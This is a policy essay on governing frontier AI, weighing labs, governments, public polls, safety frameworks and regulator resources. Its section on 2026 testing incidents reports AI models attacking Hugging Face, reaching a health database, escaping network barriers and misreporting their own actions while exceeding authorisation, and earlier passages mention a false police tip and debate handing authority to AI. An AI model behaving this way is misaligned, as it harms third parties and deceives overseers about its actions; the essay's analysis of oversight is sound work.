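# Who can be trusted to govern advanced AI: companies, governments and the pressure of international competition

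## Who decides about advanced AI today, and what trusting them would require

The governance of advanced AI is the mix of laws, company rules and political pressure that determines how people build and use the most capable AI systems. A few companies make these systems, and a few governments have legal power over those companies. Both groups have rivals, which affects how cautious they can be.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, draft a contract or work through a proof. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so legislators tend to define frontier models by the computing power used in training, the stage at which a model learns from data. The European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.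 Companies that train such models are called frontier developers, or labs. The leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, all American and answerable to the US federal government and the states in which they operate. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which are among the strongest Chinese developers, answer to the Chinese government.

### The decision to train, release or withdraw

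When a new model may be dangerous, somebody could stop it during training, at release, or afterwards by withdrawing it. In the United States, the developer usually decides at every stage. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a largely hands-off federal government and a president who has endorsed a framework for companies to regulate themselves. The framework's centrepiece is the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge of September 2026. But the government still claims the power to intervene. Only weeks after the president endorsed the voluntary system, a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting security incidents and remedying the harm was "not optional" for companies. The declaration followed Anthropic's disclosure that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly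 with government websites.

Other jurisdictions have binding rules. The EU requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and China requires a security assessment before a company releases a chatbot to the public. Even there, the staff training a model will normally be the first to learn that it is dangerous.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people in the debate wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a recent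 model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Anonymous sources cannot establish how many employees hold these views, but the companies' replies leave little doubt that executives decide what to train and release, under rules the companies wrote.

Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and recent events support this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models, so an overseer with power only over public releases would have had no release to block.

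A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off. Once the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have been published or leaked, the company cannot recall the copies, so a decision to release them is in practice final. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, recall that Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its debut.

### Trust and trustworthiness

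Arguments about who should hold these powers often turn into arguments about whom people trust. Philosophers distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the person who relies on someone else, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person relied on. Each can exist without the other, since people trust swindlers and distrust honest doctors. Onora O'Neill, the British philosopher who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, concludes that "more trust" is a poor goal. In her view, people do well to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which requires evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the particular matter at hand. Someone might reasonably trust a lab to write good software but not to judge when its own product is too dangerous to sell.

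Scholars disagree about what counts as good evidence of trustworthiness. Annette Baier, in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), treated trust as reliance on another's goodwill. Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), emphasized interest, arguing that I trust you because I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests into account. Baier's account seems closer to the truth about friends, but Hardin's is more useful for judging a company or a ministry. Staff come and go, and outsiders cannot inspect their motives, but outsiders can at least find out who pays whom and who loses by telling the truth.

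### Four tests for an overseer

Four tests help show whether anyone proposing to oversee frontier AI, such as a company, ministry, auditor or treaty body, can be trusted.

- Knowledge: does the overseer understand the model well enough to judge the danger, and can it see the evidence?
- Incentive: does it gain from honest oversight, or lose by it?
- Authority: can it stop a dangerous system in time, against the developer's wishes?
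- Accountability: who can find out that the overseer has gone wrong, and correct or replace it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, shows how the tests work. It gains knowledge because the law requires companies to hand over their laboratory, animal and human results, and its own scientists reanalyse the data and inspect factories and trial sites. Its authority is strong because it acts early and the company bears the burden of proof. The agency can halt a human trial before the first patient takes the drug, refuse approval, or withdraw approval later.

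Reviewers' incentives are less clear. Ethics rules restrict their holdings of drug-company shares, but since 1992 the companies have paid fees that now cover more than half the cost of reviewing their drugs. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public is far more likely to blame them for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

The courts, Congress and panels of outside advisers who meet in public hold the FDA accountable. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the company Biogen, although no member of its advisory panel had voted that the evidence was good enough. A congressional investigation later found irregularities in the agency's dealings with Biogen, which has since abandoned the drug. The FDA had ample knowledge and authority but still made a doubtful decision, and outsiders could see that it was doubtful because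 they had access to the votes and the data. O'Neill warns that accountability by targets and paperwork can lead professionals to serve their auditors instead of the public, so it matters how professionals are checked as well as how much.

Frontier AI in the United States has no counterpart to this system. Bremmer and Suleyman argued in 2023 that only the developers understood most of what they were building, and that governments neither understood nor controlled it. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, and the essay recommends including such companies in negotiations, so the diagnosis is partly self-interested. It is still a fair first sketch. Companies' main strength is their knowledge, and their main weakness is their incentives, because delay costs them money. Governments have authority in principle because they can make law and use force, but they depend on the companies for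 much of what they know.

Governments have incentive problems too. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public, usually because the industry supplies the regulator's information, its money or its officials' next jobs. People in AI politics also use the term to attack opponents. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was trying to frighten officials into rules that would suit his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. He may well be right, but Anthropic would still have a commercial interest in the rules, which could benefit both the company and the public.

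A national champion is a company that a state favours and protects because it considers the company's success a national interest. A government with a champion in the AI race has a reason not to examine the company's safety record too closely, which weakens the incentive test even if no official receives any money.

Promises might fill some of the gap if they are credible commitments, which others can rely on because breaking them would hurt the promiser more than keeping them. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) reports that the pledge virtually disappeared in that month's revision, and that the company's chief scientist said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This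 means that keeping the pledge had come to hurt the company more than dropping it would. The essay, written by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, also accuses governments of regulating when it is politically expedient, with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as its leading example.

### What the public thinks

Opinion polls measure trust as an attitude, and in the United States that trust is low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all.

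The federal government fares only somewhat better. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a January survey of 1,005 registered voters, in which 36% had a great deal of confidence or some confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly and 63% did not. That doubt has held fairly steady since 2023, under presidents of both parties, although confidence was higher (57%) among supporters of the sitting president's movement. In May, YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), and two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use.

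Most Americans want AI to be regulated. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found 66% in favour of more regulation, including 61% of Republicans. Its respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. The 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), surveyed in September, tended to see AI as a shared responsibility of companies and government. Most of them also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so the public feels the same race pressure (the incentive to accept more risk because a rival may otherwise get ahead) as the people it distrusts.

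The best figures for comparing countries are a little older. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share in each country who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, and the United States had the lowest share. The table sets these shares beside the 2026 trust index from the public relations firm Edelman (2026). That index averages people's trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations, and is not specific to AI.

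| Country | Stanford HAI: trust own government to regulate AI responsibly, 2025 (%) | Edelman: general trust in institutions, 2026 (index) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 47 |
| Japan | 32 | 38 |
| Britain | 39 | 44 |
| France | 42 | 42 |
| Germany | 49 | 44 |
| India | 65 | 74 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 73 |
| Singapore | 81 | 64 |
| China | no figure | 80 |

The two columns roughly rise together, so much of people's trust in their government on AI probably reflects their general view of institutions. The United States is a partial exception, because Americans trust their institutions a little more than the French or the Germans do but trust their government less on AI.

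*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) used parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with technology firms, research institutes and the EU in between. This is compatible with the low American figures, because Americans can trust their government more than the alternatives and still not trust it much. Third countries are sceptical of both powers. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

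Small changes in a survey question's wording can change the answers a good deal, so any single figure for trust is weak evidence. In the spring of 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while 44% told Pew they trusted it to do so "effectively". Chinese answers need even more care. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in *The China Quarterly* in 2024 that over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. The figure fell to between 50% and 70% in list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements they agree with and so never reveal their view of any one of them.

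Polls show which arrangements voters might accept, which matters because an overseer whom nobody believes will struggle to get its warnings heard. But they can't establish whether an overseer passes the four tests, since hardly any respondents have seen a lab's internal safety results or know what a ministry's inspectors can check.

### Handing decisions to AI itself

If people trust neither companies nor governments, they might consider giving some decisions to AI systems, and in November 2026 the heads of the leading labs argued about this in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human. Proponents of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving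 cars are safer, it is logical for people to drive far less. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, objected to any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that losing all agency in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute the idea to him. He wrote that the old argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. His reply depends on a distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task such as driving a car, which Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*; Axios, which had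 published the original report, stood by it. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives little help with the decisions at issue here, because judging whether the next model is safe to train is both a technical task and an exercise of power over everyone else. An AI overseer might be very knowledgeable, but its incentives would come from the training its developer gave it, and nobody has a tested way of holding it to account. Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but didn't say where they should lie. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

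## How AI companies govern themselves, and what happens to their promises under competition

Executives at the labs already decide what to train and release, and Jade Leung, then a governance researcher at Oxford, made a serious case in a 2018 talk for leaving those decisions with them. She granted that only states can pass laws and only they have an explicit duty to provide public goods. But she argued that legislation tends to treat a technology as fixed, while AI changes fast. Governments also lack the expertise to judge where AI is heading, so they either clamp down early out of fear or do too little too late. And a state's authority stops at its border, whereas a large company already manages staff, suppliers and customers in many countries.

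Leung assumed that companies care about profit and argued that this alone gives them reasons to be careful. Carelessness can lead to costly regulation and drive away customers and employees, and a company needs a functioning society to sell to. As one precedent, she cited firms that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious intent on their own initiative. The US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later.

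AI has since followed a similar path. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. By March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had drawn on them for binding rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

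Companies can also act faster than legislatures. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The next day it published the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

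Leung herself did not think companies could govern AI well enough on their own. She wanted outside organisations to monitor compliance, and she conceded that some companies do not care about safety and can get away with it. This matters because careful companies will struggle to stay careful if careless competitors prosper.

### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

A safety framework is a chain of if-then rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts with a list of three dangerous abilities that the company tracks: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. To be listed, an ability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be new and measurable,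 and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria.

Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Some thresholds are imprecise. In AI research, one sign of the Critical level is a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) objects that this sign has no operational definition.

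Staff then test the model, starting with automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. If the results are unclear, experts can test further. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

If the model is rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to vetted users. If the model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

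At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's scaling policy.

| Step | Who decides at OpenAI | Who decides at Anthropic (2026 policy) |
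|---|---|---|
| Listing dangers and setting thresholds | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and scaling officer |
| Judging test results | The advisory group, subject to leadership | The chief executive and scaling officer |
| Judging safeguards | The advisory group recommends, leadership decides | The chief executive and scaling officer |
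| Releasing the model | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and scaling officer, plus the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases |
| Overruling the decision | The board | The board, through its general power over the chief executive |

Nobody outside OpenAI has a veto at any step. The company promises outside testing when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) links its procedures to its legal duties in California and the EU, which gives outsiders some influence over whether it follows those procedures.

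Astra was the first real test of the Critical rule. In August, OpenAI allowed work that met its new security controls to continue rather than halting completely. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards for its release. GPT-6 Astra was on the market before the end of the month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). This may be consistent with the framework, since the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework's strictest rule then applies only until OpenAI judges its own safeguards adequate.

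### Trusts, foundations and boards

Chief executives make the final decision on most releases, so it matters who can dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's special class of shares lets it elect a majority of the directors. It has little direct power over any particular model, although that power grew in 2026. The board and the Trust must now both approve a risk assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. An April revision, recorded in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, lets the Trust demand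 an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve or reject the reviewers. In most cases, though, trustees could stop a release only through the directors they elect. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's history shows that formal control of a company can mean little in practice. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They had full legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not enforce their decision against employees who had valuable shares and could move to Microsoft.

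When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On paper, this gives the committee more power over a single model than Anthropic's trustees have. However, the two OpenAI boards share most of their members. An essay in Just Security points out that the committee's decisions are not public, and that its existence did not prevent OpenAI from giving its chatbot mental health features despite calls for caution from former employees and others.

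A stock market listing, for which Anthropic has filed, could help or hurt. Listed companies risk lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors, so a listing makes false claims about safety riskier. It also makes the public-benefit duty easier to enforce, because shareholders in a listed Delaware company can sue with $2 million worth of shares, while those in an unlisted one need 2% of the shares. But new investors will expect growth, and staff who own shares will be able to see immediately how much a delayed model costs them. Shareholders may also be unable to restrain the people in charge, even at a listed company. The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold special shares that give them most of the votes.

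### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge in February 2026 is the clearest evidence of how competition affects a company's promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what the company would do if its safeguards fell behind its models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry.

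| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a model's abilities | Use equivalent stopgaps; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general commitment to pause |
| A model in training reaches a level that needs better security | Pause training until the security is in place | No general commitment to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Same rules as in any other case | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while the lead lasts |
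| All leading rivals have strong safeguards | Same rules as in any other case | Match or exceed them, and delay until able to |
| A rival close behind has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No commitment to delay |
| Protecting weights against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended to the industry |

The earlier promise was not quite as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund found a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The main change is therefore that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too, whereas before it started from strict ones and could relax them if rivals were careless. The company has kept its existing protections against chemical and biological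 misuse.

Anthropic's stated reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who holds back alone loses out. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its models now passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The company added that US government policy had shifted towards competitiveness, and that it could not reach the highest level of security against theft without help from national security agencies.

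These are good reasons, but the new commitments to delay apply when a company would lose the least ground by waiting, because it has a clear lead or its rivals are all taking similar care. Anthropic has promised nothing specific for a close race against a careless rival, which is where the public most needs someone to hold back. It also withdrew the pledge before it had lost the race by keeping it, and concedes in the 2026 policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

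Critics have been less harsh than one might expect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them quietly later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and noted that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally.

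The reports Anthropic writes give outsiders information, but they don't bind the company to act on it. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it or if the public report on an extremely capable model omits important information. An April revision added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. It may well pause, but a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on a commitment only to consider it.

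### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

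The clause has some logic, because if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, strict limits on a second model may protect nobody while driving customers to the first. But it also makes the rival's safeguards the benchmark. OpenAI could satisfy the last condition by staying slightly above a very low standard, and a third company with the same clause could then set its safeguards between the two. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and each new release can look harmless compared with the risks earlier releases have already created. The duty to announce the change is probably the more useful check, because outsiders can see whether the company has kept it.

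### Grades for earlier pledges

Researchers have also checked whether companies keep promises that contain no escape clause. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments first agreed with the Biden administration in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The researchers used a detailed scoring scheme for each commitment to assess what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them scoring zero.

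Those low scores are partly a result of the method. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, because describing the defences could help a thief. So the study is better evidence of how open companies are than of how they behave. Even so, a promise does little to earn trust if nobody outside the company can check it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts assessed eight developers on 35 indicators, including their safety frameworks and their plans for controlling systems more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent loss of control. The institute wants much tighter limits on AI, and a different panel might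 have graded more generously. The ranking is more informative than the grades, because the companies with the most developed frameworks also ranked highest.

### The testing incidents of 2026 and a cancelled release

The strongest argument for company governance is that developers know their own systems best, but in 2026 OpenAI gave people reason to doubt that they do. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) mentions a separate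 case in which an experimental OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system database.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

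On 20 September another research model in training nevertheless got past OpenAI's network barriers and gained limited access to the internet, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

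Much of what outsiders know about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies' own posts. A company that looked less hard for problems or published less would seem safer, so OpenAI's record is not enough to conclude that it is the most careless of the labs. The incidents do show that a developer can have a detailed framework, a large safety staff and strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment, and still not know what its model is doing.

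Eight days after the second escape, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had given false accounts of its own actions more often than its predecessor, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar". Just before its developer conference, the company gave up a more capable product that it had meant to build into ChatGPT and its coding tool.

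OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but it was easier than it first appears. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so its customers already had new products. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the company also expected to use the cancelled model as a base for later ones. And customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the model as well as a safety reason. It would be harder to cancel a model that customers loved but that endangered other people, when a rival was about to release something similar.

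### The four tests applied to companies

The labs know more about their models than any other candidate for governing AI does, because only they see a model throughout its training. Their advantage is smaller than Leung supposed in 2018, when she expected developers to understand their technology as it changed. Anthropic cannot say how dangerous its models' biological knowledge is, and OpenAI missed an escape that better monitoring might have caught.

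Companies' incentives are mixed, and competition makes them worse. Concern about reputation, staff opinion and regulation gives companies some reason to be cautious, and probably explains much of their restraint in 2026. That reason weakens as delay puts them at a greater disadvantage. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, as Rai notes, though each could slow his own company without anyone's permission. They may think their companies would fall too far behind if they slowed down alone, or they may simply want their rivals to slow down too, and outsiders have no good way of telling which.

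A lab has more immediate authority over its own models than any regulator has, as long as the weights have not leaked, but it has no authority over its competitors' models. Even a perfectly run company therefore could not keep the overall risk low on its own.

Companies do worst on accountability. The executives who want to release a model usually also judge whether it is safe, under rules their companies can rewrite. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust could in principle correct them, but neither has yet publicly stopped a release against a chief executive's wishes. People outside the company who would bear the consequences of a bad decision have no vote on it, and they often learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them.

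## Governments as regulators: law, expertise and pace

Accountability is the labs' weakest point, and governments have the best claim to supply it. Voters can dismiss the politicians who write the rules, and courts can overturn a regulator's decision. Only governments, and bodies they authorize, can compel a developer to hand over evidence and punish one that refuses or lies. Because a law applies to every competitor in a market, a careful company need not put itself at a disadvantage by obeying it.

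A government that cannot compel AI developers to submit to oversight depends on their cooperation, as Britain found in 2026. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving access to AISI or any other organisation outside the United States. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from Britain until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. Britain could only negotiate, and Washington dropped the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) recounts. AISI was soon testing the latest models again, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still thought that a country using someone else's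 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The European Commission was meanwhile sending developers formal questions, and it can fine companies that ignore them.

### The work of a regulator

A regulator has to learn what a system can do, set a rule, check that companies obey it, and act against those that don't. AI makes each of these jobs harder.

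American officials crash-test cars to measure their safety, but no comparable standard test exists for AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Test results also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The institute has since found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the pace has increased.

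Writing rules for a product is difficult when nobody can list its uses in advance. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The computing thresholds they chose are easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

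Inspectors depend heavily on the records a company keeps. If an inspector had asked OpenAI for monitoring records of the model that attacked Hugging Face, there would have been none to hand over. A law can require companies to keep such records, but someone first has to realise they are missing.

Enforcement works best against a company with offices and sales in the regulator's territory, and badly against copies of published weights. Punishing a foreign company may also provoke its government. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law.

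### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, applied the dilemma to AI in a 2023 essay for Just Security. He observed that most governments were trying to predict harms, for example by setting up research institutes, whereas Collingridge had recommended keeping decisions flexible enough to reverse. Chesterman also thought that those with the most power to regulate AI had the least interest in doing so, and that states worried more about overregulating than underregulating because strict rules might drive innovation abroad.

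The dilemma has changed since he wrote. Regulators now know that AI agents will break into other people's computers, because some have. But the disadvantages of acting late have grown, since companies have built AI models into their work and nobody can recall published weights. Slow legislation makes this worse. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and an ability that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in those two years.

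Late regulation can still succeed. The US Congress did not create national safety standards for cars until 1966, and deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three-quarters, although better roads and medicine helped. But well over a million Americans had died on the roads before 1966, and carmakers could at least recall defective vehicles, which may not be possible with AI models. The history of cars therefore suggests that regulating AI late could still help, but it doesn't justify waiting. The AI Act follows some of Collingridge's advice, because the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law.

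### Staff, money and access

The main US federal body that tests frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. Congress has given it $10 million in each of the last three budget years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan raises this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who leads on AI, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year.

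The British institute has roughly six times CAISSI's funding if the loan counts, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for it in October. In Brussels, the AI Office has about 145 staff, of whom about 35 oversee the most powerful models, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate that the job needs more than 150. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* also put the unit's current staff at about 35. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

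| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | £66m before the October increase | no separate figure |
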